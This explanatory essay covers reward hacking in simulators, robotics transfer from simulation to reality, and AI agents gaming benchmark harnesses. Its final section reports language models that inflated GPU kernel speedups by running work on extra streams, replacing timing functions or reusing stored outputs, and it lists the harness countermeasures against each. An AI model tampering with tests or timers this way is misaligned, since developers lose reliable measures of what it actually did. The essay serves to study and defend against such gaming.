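In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

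These solutions applied an enormous force. The number was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99,999. The simulator then recorded no force at all and gave a perfect score to a controller that would have wrecked a real aircraft. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Under the usual standard a floating-point number that is too large becomes infinity, not zero, so the program may have converted the force to a whole number somewhere.)

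A formula can also fail without any fault in the arithmetic. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their well-tested model of the forces between atoms supplied the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues do not give the physicists' formula, but a common one for the energy of two atoms at distance *r* shows how this can happen:

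energy = *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

Here *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants that researchers fit to data. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction, and the formula works well at ordinary distances. As *r* approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at *A* while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls toward minus infinity. No one who studies real carbon would evaluate the formula at such short distances, but nothing in the formula keeps a search for the lowest energy away from them.

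### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulator at OpenAI. At each time step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The arena contained boxes and ramps that agents could move, grab and lock in place, but nothing rewarded using them.

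After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them in place. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it across the floor to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

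A person standing on a crate can't drive it steadily across a floor by pushing on it, because pushing the crate forward also pushes the person back. The program moved the simulated agents by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. Grabbing a box attached the agent to it, so the force moved both. This exploit involves no numerical error, so a shorter time step would not have prevented it. The programmers had defined movement in a way that suits an agent on the floor but makes no sense for one on top of a box.

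The agents also exploited the engine in other ways, according to Packt Hub's summary of the project. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by abusing the contact physics, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, adds an episode from the early builds, when the arena had no boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, until the developers enclosed the arena and penalized agents for leaving it. Packt Hub reports that they ran with a box, and only in rare cases, so the details are uncertain. Unlike surfing, this trick would also work on a real field without fences, because the fault was the task's missing boundary rather than the physics.

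Dharna and colleagues also report a case from StarCraft II, a strategy game that researchers had adapted for training teams of agents. Rewards rose as hoped in early experiments, but when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. Both programs worked as their developers intended, and the fault lay in how control passed from one to the other.

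### Patches and debugging

Fixing one error often reveals another. When the physicists working with Punch changed their model so that atoms could no longer share a point, the search found another solution that scored very well but broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Suppose that in some simulator, legitimate walking scores 10 points, exploiting one bug scores 50 and exploiting another scores 30. The search will tend to settle on the first bug, and the second may never show up because creatures that use it lose to those that use the first. Once the developers fix the first bug, creatures that use the second win. Once they fix that too, the creatures walk, even if the simulator still contains an error worth 8 points. Sims's creatures reached this stage, and after the patches they evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The simulator may still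 have contained errors, but no remaining error both scored higher than legitimate movement and was easy enough for that search to find. A longer search, or a task on which legitimate behavior scores lower, could expose another error.

Lehman and colleagues call this kind of exploit "unintended debugging". It is useful because the search both points to a fault and produces a creature that triggers it every time. Feldt went on to propose using evolution to test software, and later researchers recognized this work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

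As a way to find bugs, though, a search favors errors that help candidates, because it keeps those candidates and discards the ones that an error harms. If a bug makes one good design look bad, the search discards that design and nobody learns why. A bug that hampers every candidate is easier to notice. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when the search began to take five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around. The researchers found the bug when they watched the robot move.

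Several of these faults would have gone unnoticed if researchers had looked only at scores. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post from a University of Tsukuba laboratory, describes a student who evolved soft robots and sent in a graph of the best score in each generation. The curve rose and then leveled off, as it should in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot using a physics bug to fly away. The post warns that the same thing could happen in problems that are harder to visualize, where a video would not help.

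### Learned simulators

Programmers wrote all the simulators described so far. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. The network predicts what happens next given the current situation and an action, and an agent can train on these predictions instead of in the real environment. The network's errors don't come from a particular line of code, and they tend to be worst in situations that are rare in the recordings.

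Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the network's version of the game. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 in the actual game counted as success.

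In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move to make it vanish. Nothing like this is possible in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the network's internal state as well as its predictions, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. This access made it easier to find movements that pushed the network into errors.

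They tried to make cheating harder by adding randomness. A setting called temperature controls how freely the network picks among the possible next frames, and they trained a controller at each of several temperatures.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
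| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had nearly perfect scores in the model but did no better in the actual game than a player acting at random, who averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. Scores in the model fell as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to try the controllers in the actual game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

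According to *World Models*, at a temperature of 0.10 the network never moved into the states where monsters shoot, whatever the player did. The controller therefore had nothing to exploit and no reason to learn to dodge, even though the result looks like extreme cheating.

Researchers now train robots in a similar way, with video generators as the world models. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train policies (learned rules for choosing a robot's actions) that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Practice on a real robot is slow, so the policy practices in generated video, and another network judges whether it has succeeded. In one example, the video shows the gripper picking up an object, but the same actions fail in reality. If training rewards the imaginary success, the policy learns to produce more of it. *HaWMPO* (2026) also warns that policies may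 exploit a world model's biases instead of learning actions that work.

Jiang and colleagues describe two ways the errors grow. The generator builds each stretch of video on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake affects everything after it. As the policy improves, it also behaves less like the policy in the recordings, which takes the generator into situations that were rare in its training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. A search in a learned simulator therefore tends to move toward the states where the simulator is least reliable, even before it finds any particular error.

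To limit this, Jiang and colleagues start many of the practice runs close to the decisive moment of a task, often at a point where the current policy has failed. This should help because the generated videos can be shorter. In a hypothetical case where each generated frame has a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a serious error, about 40 percent of 512-frame videos would contain one, compared with about 6 percent of 64-frame videos. Partway through training, the researchers also collect new recordings from the improved policy and update the generator with them.

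Jiang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks, starting from policies trained on very few demonstrations. Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method that trained in a learned model without these safeguards reached 50.9 percent and brought no improvement on the longest tasks. Part of the difference may come from the newer method's larger video generator. LIBERO is itself a simulator, so these figures measure how well success carries over from a learned simulator to a hand-written one, though the team also reports gains on physical robots.

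A learned model can mislead testers even when no policy has trained against it. *GroundedDream* (2026) describes an experiment that ran several versions of a robot policy in both world models and a conventional simulator. Two of the world models consistently overestimated the policies' success rates, especially those of weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure, so it may keep predicting success after a policy has gone wrong. The experiment's improved model agreed better with the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that policies trained in imagination still need evaluation through real interaction, or at least interaction held back from training.

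### From artifacts to omitted channels

Nearly all of these exploits depend on errors in the simulator. A real swimmer gains nothing from twitching, and fireballs in the actual game don't vanish when the player steps aside. The exploits are evidence that a search can find a rare error and use it routinely, but not that the real world contains exploitable effects that a simulator leaves out.

These cases do bear on that question indirectly. The developers missed errors in programs they had written themselves and could read line by line, so they probably also left out parts of the world that never occurred to them. But Layzell's radio circuits are much better evidence than the flying robots of what a search does with access to real hardware.

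How often simulated creatures exploit errors in their physics is a poor guide to how often a real system would find a channel the tester left out. Errors in physics engines let creatures gain energy from nothing and pass through the ground, which is impossible in the real world, so some of the easiest exploits have no physical counterpart. Omitted channels in real systems may be harder to find or less useful.

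The low-temperature version of Doom comes closest to an omitted channel. Fireballs affect the player in the game, but they were missing from the world where the controller trained. More training there would not have revealed them, because the controller already had a nearly perfect score.

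## From simulator to real robot

A policy that works only in simulation can damage the robot that runs it, so roboticists have spent decades measuring the reality gap and trying to reduce it. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the two environments, for instance in how a foot slips on a floor. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy:

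performance gap = | average score in simulation − average score in reality |

A simulator that is badly wrong about friction may cause no performance gap for a drone that never touches the ground, but a much more accurate simulator can still cause a large gap if the policy depends on the one thing the simulator gets wrong.

### The parts of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen sources of mismatch. Most of them fall under four headings.

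| Part of the gap | What simulators usually assume | What real robots encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid bodies that touch at points and follow a simple friction rule | Materials that deform, friction that changes with speed, contacts that switch between sticking and slipping |
| Actuators and delay | Motors that deliver the commanded torque at once | Lag, play in the gears, dead zones near zero speed, and filters hidden in the manufacturer's firmware |
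| Sensing | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors that depend on motion, temperature and surface, and that persist from one reading to the next |
| Appearance | Clean scenes and an ideal camera | Lens flare, distortion during fast movement, clutter and uneven light |

Many of these are inaccuracies, but some are omissions. Simulators rarely include a battery, for example. A real battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a heavy current, which reduces the torque available. A policy on a real robot can therefore briefly weaken its motors by accelerating hard, which is impossible in a simulator without a battery. Most simulators also leave out wear, heat, lost radio messages and the safety systems that stop a real robot at a virtual wall.

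### Nine navigation models in one room

The cleanest measurement of how well simulated scores predict real ones comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020). The team set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a 6.5 by 10 meter laboratory, scanned each arrangement in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. A small wheeled robot had to drive to a series of points in the real room, and a simulated copy had to do the same in the scan. The robot received the distance and direction to its goal but no map, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimeters.

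The team tested nine models, which differed in their cameras and in the simulator settings used to train them. All nine had trained only in simulation, in scans of other buildings. Each model attempted every route three times, with five routes per arrangement, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

Kadian and colleagues began with settings close to those of a 2019 competition. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates in the real room varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.60 for a second score, which also rewards short routes. By that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in reality, so the winner of a contest held in the simulator might not have been the best model in the real room.

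One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, a common choice in simulators because it makes steering smoother for human users. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through an obstacle. The models learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, and some of their recorded routes were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

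The team then looked for simulator settings that would have predicted the real results better. They kept the models fixed and tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Predictions were best with sliding off and no movement error. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, the correlation for the route score rose to 0.875, and only 5 pairs of models still ranked in a different order in the simulator than on the real robot. The movement errors came from measurements of real robots, yet including them made the simulator less predictive.

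In Kadian and colleagues' experiment, sliding seems to have distorted the simulated scores more than it hurt the policies' performance on the real robot. The three models trained with sliding had route scores of 0.58 to 0.64 on the real robot, and the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. These results are milder than the paper's statement that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, though the two groups also trained with different levels of movement error, so the comparison isn't a clean one. Sliding also inflated the simulated scores of models that had never trained with it. One of them, which used an ordinary color camera, scored 0.69 in the simulator with sliding, 0.42 without it, and 0.44 on the real robot.

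### What a high correlation leaves open

The measure is the ordinary Pearson correlation. For model *i*, let *x*ᵢ be its score in simulation and *y*ᵢ its score in reality, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all models:

correlation = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores are little help in predicting real ones. It measures agreement about the differences between models, not about how good they are. If three models succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in simulation but 45, 40 and 35 percent in reality, the correlation is 1, although every model does half as well as its simulated score suggests.

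The correlation of 0.844 is also imprecise because it rests on only nine models. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.41 to 0.97. Even this interval is optimistic, because the team chose the settings that best fitted those nine models and did not report a test on new ones.

The correlation also reflects only behavior that occurred in the tests, which matters more for omitted channels. Kadian and colleagues used boxy obstacles because the robot's camera and laser scanner could both detect them easily, and avoided furniture with thin legs. The room had no glass door, so the correlation would have been the same even if none of the nine models could detect one.

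A later experiment found that policies trained in simulation can fail on real robots even when simulated and real results are highly correlated. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five visual encoders, networks that turn camera images into a compact description for a robot's policy. They trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and a matching set on real ones, and tested each set in the setting where it was trained. The correlation between the two sets of results was about 0.9. When they ran the simulation-trained policies on real robots, the policies that had reached a target position in 80 to 97 percent of simulated attempts failed every time, as did those for picking up a bottle.

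So the simulator was a good guide to which encoder to use, but training a robot arm in it did not work for those two tasks. Silwal and colleagues had matched the look of the scenes but had not carefully matched the dynamics or the camera's exact position, so ordinary calibration errors could explain the failures without any unusual channel.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

Developers can also overestimate a policy when the simulator's physics is correct. They usually don't know the real system's exact mass or friction, so they train on a sample of plausible settings and keep the policy that scores best. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show that this score overstates the policy's performance on average, and call the excess the simulation optimization bias.

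Let *θ* stand for a policy and *ξ* for a simulator setting, such as a particular combination of mass and friction. *J*(*θ*, *ξ*) is the policy's score in that setting, and *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*) is its average score over *n* randomly sampled settings. Writing E for the average over random draws, the inequality is:

E[ max over *θ* of *Ĵ*ₙ(*θ*) ] ≥ max over *θ* of E[ *J*(*θ*, *ξ*) ]

The left side is the average score developers see when they pick the winner on their sample. The right side is the true average score of the best possible policy. The inequality holds because the best policy scores too high on some random samples and too low on others, but these errors average out. The winner on each sample scores at least as well as the best policy does on that sample, so the winners' average can't be lower than the best policy's true average.

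In a made-up example, a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Policy A scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, policy B does the reverse, and policy C scores 6 on both. The true averages are 5, 5 and 6, so C is best. But if the policies are tested on only one sampled floor, either A or B will score 10 and appear best.

| Floors sampled | Average score of the winner on the sample | Overstatement |
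|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.48 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 6.01 | 0.01 |

More samples remove this bias, but only for the kinds of floor sampled. If the real building also has an unsampled wet floor on which C scores 0, the last row will look just as reassuring.

Muratore and colleagues based a training method on the inequality. It trains a candidate policy on some sampled settings, trains several rival policies on fresh samples, and measures how far the candidate falls short of each rival on the settings that rival was trained on. If the shortfall might be too large, the method starts again with more settings. When it stops, the developers get an approximate statistical guarantee that assumes the real system lies within the range of sampled settings. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine.

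They tested the method on two small devices, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on one fixed setting solved both tasks in simulation but failed in nearly every real trial, while most policies trained on varied settings worked. All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the plate. The team suspected the cause was effects missing from the model where the cart's plastic gear meets its track, such as heavy wear on the gear.

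### Adding noise and simulating less

Jakobi's solution in the 1990s was to simulate less. The programmer picks the few interactions that the behavior needs, such as how a distance sensor responds to a wall, and models those reasonably well. The rest of the simulation varies randomly from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on an arbitrary detail will then score well in some trials and badly in others, so the search will favor controllers that ignore such details. Small random variations in the modeled interactions also favor controllers that tolerate inaccuracy.

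Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, say this method had some success on a six-legged robot. But they object that Jakobi gave no general procedure for deciding what to make noisy and by how much, which is especially hard to judge for walking robots.

Random variation in a simulator is a good defense against simulator artifacts because it makes them unreliable, but it can't add a channel that the simulator omits. Random voltages in a simulation of Layzell's circuit board would have favored circuits that tolerate interference, but they would not have reproduced the signals from the PCs.

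### Avoiding what the simulator gets wrong

Mouret and colleagues keep the simulator unchanged and steer the search away from behavior the simulator predicts badly. Their test robot had four legs and eight motors, and two parameters controlled its gait. The score was the distance it walked in ten seconds. When they searched only in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in the simulator but 411 on the robot.

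Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map nearly every possible gait with 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, but the robot's map seemed to have only one. Still, gaits in one region covered more than 900 millimeters both in the simulator and on the robot, so the search only had to find that region.

Their method, the transferability approach, starts with a few gaits tested on the real robot. For each one, it measures how far the robot's actual path departs from the simulated path. It fits a function that predicts this mismatch for untested gaits from three features of the simulated walk: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's center and its final heading. The search looks for gaits that go far and have a small predicted mismatch. Every 20 generations, the experimenters try the most unusual gait in the population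 on the robot and update the function.

About ten tests on the real robot were enough to find gaits that performed much the same in simulation and in reality. These gaits beat those found by searching directly on the robot with 20 tests, but fell short of the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimeters.

This approach doesn't vary the simulator's parameters. Because it uses real tests, an unmodeled effect can show up as a mismatch, but only if one of the tested gaits triggers the effect and the effect changes the robot's path. A gait that slowly overheated a motor might look safe in a ten-second walk. The search avoids helpful surprises along with harmful ones, and testers may not learn what caused them.

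### Fitting the simulator to the robot

In system identification, engineers record how the real robot moves and adjust the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, until it reproduces the recordings. This can greatly reduce inaccuracy, but if the simulator leaves out an effect, the fitting tends to compensate by giving one of the parameters a wrong value.

Suppose a motor is meant to push a 2-kilogram cart with a force of 10 newtons, against 2 newtons of friction. A weak battery reduces the push to 9 newtons, so the cart accelerates at (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5 meters per second squared. The simulator doesn't model the battery and assumes a push of 10 newtons, so the engineers can match the recording only by setting friction to 3 newtons. That setting makes the simulator wrong about other runs. With the motor off, for instance, it predicts that the cart will slow at 1.5 meters per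 second squared, but the real cart slows at 1.

Engineers can also let a neural network learn the remaining differences between the simulator and the robot. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe how Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the formula for the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a network trained on real motor data. Policies trained in the improved simulator worked on the robot without further training, and the robot could get up after a fall. Such a network can capture an effect nobody has named, which makes it a partial exception to the rule that a simulator contains only what somebody thought of. But the motor data must contain the effect, and engineers still choose which variables to record.

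### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization trains one policy on many versions of a simulator instead of looking for the most accurate one. At the start of each practice run, the program draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, delay, lighting and surface texture. The policy learns to do well on average across these versions, and developers hope the real world will resemble one more of them. In an early demonstration that He and Xu cite, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

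If the randomization ranges are too narrow, they may miss the real values, and if they are too wide, the policy becomes overcautious. Fixed ranges usually lead to worse final performance than ranges adjusted during training, according to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021).

A simulator calculates the next state of the world with a rule:

next state = *f*(current state, action, *ξ*)

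Randomization changes *ξ* but leaves *f* and the list of state variables unchanged. Suppose that each practice run draws a motor strength between 80 and 120 percent of normal. The policy will learn to manage with weak motors, but it will never encounter motors that weaken because it has just accelerated hard, as happens on a robot with a real battery. Widening the range doesn't make motor strength depend on recent acceleration. A programmer can add a battery to *f* and randomize its properties too, but must first think to include it.

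He and Xu report a case where this limit mattered. Tan and colleagues could not get a four-legged robot to walk by randomizing the dynamics alone. They first had to improve the model of its motors, and then randomized what was still uncertain.

### Robots that coped with conditions nobody simulated

These methods often work even though the simulator doesn't contain everything that affects a robot. He and Xu describe an ANYmal policy that crossed varied terrain without any real-world training, and a humanoid robot, Digit, that walked outdoors after training only in simulation. Policies trained on about a thousand varied simulated bodies later controlled two commercial robots not among them. Silwal and colleagues, whose robot arms failed badly, also trained a wheeled robot to find the place shown in a photograph. With the best encoder, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts in a real apartment it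 had never seen, compared with 60 percent of attempts in simulation.

All these robots had batteries that lost voltage and parts that warmed up and wore out, and the ground outdoors surely included surfaces that no programmer had described. So leaving something out of a simulator is often harmless, even when it affects the robot.

The likely reason is that something missing from the simulator can have effects that the simulator does include. Soft ground may not be modeled, but it changes the forces on a walking robot's feet and makes its joints lag behind their commands. Random pushes, low friction and weak motors have much the same effects in simulation. The policy has to correct the disturbance but doesn't need to identify its cause. Some policies also use a short history of sensor readings to estimate the current conditions and adjust within a fraction of a second.

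Randomizing the simulator works less well when the missing physics is central to the task. He and Xu report that Matas and colleagues trained a robot arm to handle cloth in a randomized simulator. In the real world, the arm succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts at the easiest task, but in about 40 percent of attempts to fold a cloth diagonally and 47 percent of attempts to hang one up. Across several experiments with cloth, He and Xu found that randomizing more heavily did the least to close the gap between simulation and reality.

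The successes are strong evidence that a policy can tolerate effects its simulator left out, but much weaker evidence about whether a system could exploit such effects, because these policies never trained in an environment that had them.

### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Recent results range from nearly equal performance to large losses. SplatSim, a 2025 system that He and Xu describe, makes its simulated images from 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained on these images succeeded in 86.25 percent of real attempts, compared with 97.5 percent for policies trained on real data. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites drops of up to 24 to 30 percent for policies that rely on cameras. It also cites work in which changes in lighting and camera position lowered success rates by 30 to 50 percent.

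Researchers rarely check one another's results. He and Xu graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 of the papers, the comparison isolated what was supposed to have transferred. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

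*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong in a November 2026 experiment. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, searched a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5 percent), compared with 53.9 percent for the same method in simulation. With so few trials, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 57 percent, so the difference may be partly chance. The comparison is also inexact because the simulated tests took place in homes and used fewer kinds of object, and the team had to change several settings to make the method work on the robot.

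Most of the 36 failures were mundane. In 15 trials the robot mistook something else for the target, in 14 it ran out of time, and in 5 it entered an off-limits area. In the other two, it tried to walk through a glass wall. The depth camera had not detected the glass, so the navigation software planned a path through it, and Spot's own collision detection did not react either. An operator stopped the robot both times before it reached the wall.

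Simulators usually calculate depth directly from the shapes in a scene, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so a simulated pane of glass returns the same reading as a brick wall. To reveal the problem, somebody would have had to model how a depth camera responds to glass. More variation in friction and lighting would not have revealed it.

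## AI agents and the software that scores them

Developers usually test a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, on a real computer instead of in a simulator. The agent can use any channel the computer offers, including files, the operating system and often a network connection, just as Layzell's circuits could use any signal in the room. The tester's model of how a submission can influence its score is incomplete. A tester may assume that the agent edits some code, the harness runs the tests, and the results decide the score, but the agent's code may also be able to change the tests, read the answers or alter the clock.

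GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, ran into this problem years before language models could write useful code. One of its candidate repairs, described in Lehman and colleagues' collection, deleted the file of correct outputs it was scored against. GenProg changed code at random, so it could find this exploit only by chance. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about test software and file systems, so it may need far fewer attempts.

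### A clock that watches one queue

The clearest recent example involves programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. Programmers call a program that runs on a GPU a kernel. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so several teams have trained language models to write them. Many use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program written with PyTorch, a common software library for AI, and asks for a faster program that gives the same output. The score is the speedup:

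speedup = running time of the reference program / running time of the new program

A computer's main processor hands work to the GPU by placing jobs in a queue, called a stream, and then carries on without waiting. The GPU takes the jobs in each stream in order, but it can work on several streams at once. KernelBench timed a program in four steps:

1. The harness placed a start marker in the main stream.
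2. It ran the program, which placed its jobs in a stream.
3. It placed an end marker in the main stream.
4. It waited for the GPU to finish everything.

The GPU records the time at which it reaches each marker. When a program uses the main stream, its jobs lie between the two markers, and the difference between the two times is the running time. But a program can create a second stream and place its jobs there. With no jobs between the markers, the GPU reaches the second one almost immediately, so the timing ends while the calculation is still running. Because of step 4, the output is complete by the time the harness checks it, and the program passes as correct.

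Suppose the reference program and the new one each take 9 milliseconds, but the new one runs on a second stream. If the GPU reaches the timing markers 0.5 milliseconds apart, the harness reports an 18-fold speedup even though the new program is no faster.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels, using the measured speedup as the reward. In their initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8 percent) used a second stream in this way, for an apparent overall speedup of 18-fold. Telling the model not to cheat was not enough, so they changed the harness to make the main stream wait for all the others before the end marker. The final model's programs had an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold. The training procedure had also changed, so the drop from 18 doesn't measure the effect of this exploit alone.

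Extra streams are an ordinary feature of GPUs that the harness's timing method did not cover, which makes them an omitted channel. The speedup exists only in the score and is as unreal as the false energy in Sims's simulator, because anybody who used the program in a larger job would still have to wait for the whole calculation.

Li and colleagues timed each program repeatedly for 30 minutes to reduce random variation, and they checked any speedup above threefold on another GPU. More runs or more GPUs would not have exposed a program that hides its work on a second stream, because it gets the same false time on every run and every GPU.

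### Leftover answers and impossible speeds

KernelBench's check for correct output also had a flaw, which Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found while training another model to write kernels. The harness ran the reference program and then immediately ran the new program. PyTorch reuses memory that a program has finished with, so the new program's output could be assigned the memory that still held the reference program's correct answers.

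Suppose the output should contain 1,000 numbers and the new program calculates only 600 of them. The other 400 are already correct because the reference program calculated them a moment earlier, so the new program passes the check. An ordinary bug that skips part of the output is enough to cause this, and training will reward the bug because it saves time. Baronio and colleagues fixed the flaw by running the new program first. They do not report how many programs had passed because of it.

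The team also saw exploits that used no hidden channel. Some programs called the reference program, or fell back on it when their own kernel failed. Their output was correct and the reported speedup of 1.0 was accurate, but the scoring rule had not required a new kernel. The team changed the rule to give such programs a score of zero.

The fullest catalog of these exploits comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 235 kernel-writing problems and rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 percent.

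| Exploit | How it raises the score | Main countermeasure | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with shorter, less accurate numbers than the problem requires | Stricter limits on error | 259 |
| Altered timing functions | Replaces the function that reports the elapsed time | Check that the function is still the original | 134 |
| Extra streams | Runs work where the clock does not register it | Ban on extra streams | 100 |
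| Stored output | Saves the answer from the correctness check and returns it during timing | New copies of the inputs at new memory addresses for each run | 67 |
| Rarer types, such as background threads | Hide work from the clock, or skip it after the first successful check | Thread counts, repeated checks with random inputs, review by a language model | 29 |

Lower precision accounts for 44 percent of the rejections and is a plain scoring error, because the harness accepted larger errors than its designers wanted. Most of the other rejections involve something the submitted program could do that the timing procedure did not account for.

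One submission's exploit could easily have been an accident. A GPU can save time by recording a series of jobs once and then replaying it. In this submission, the recording left out the main calculation because that ran on a different stream. The first pass produced the correct output and passed the check, but the timed replays did almost nothing. A human programmer could make the same mistake, and a harness that did not detect it would reward the program whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

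These countermeasures deal with exploits that somebody has already seen. Lin and colleagues also have a test that doesn't depend on knowing the exploit. They estimate the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly do the job:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations needed / calculations per second) and (data to move / data moved per second)

For one of Lin and colleagues' problems, the estimated minimum time is 0.06 milliseconds. If that estimate is right, a program with a reported time of 0.01 milliseconds must have skipped some of the work or kept some of it from being timed, even if nobody knows how. But a program that hides only part of its work and has a reported time of 0.07 milliseconds would pass. The estimate also considers only the size of the data, so a legitimate program that takes advantage of repeated values might beat it. The researchers therefore treat a time below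 the minimum as a reason to investigate.

A stricter harness that bans extra streams also blocks legitimate uses of them. Lin and colleagues accept this because most of the kernels they care about gain little from several streams. New exploits still turn up, so a person reviews every program before it becomes a baseline for scoring others.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to what users want. Its 31 tasks come from changes developers made to real AI software, and its harness puts each new kernel back into that software. It then tests the kernel alone, the accuracy of an AI model that uses it, and the response time of the whole system. Hiding work on a second stream should gain nothing, because the rest of the system has to wait for the result. This protection would fail if the kernel could alter the clock that times the whole system.

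### Ten benchmarks and eight classes of flaw

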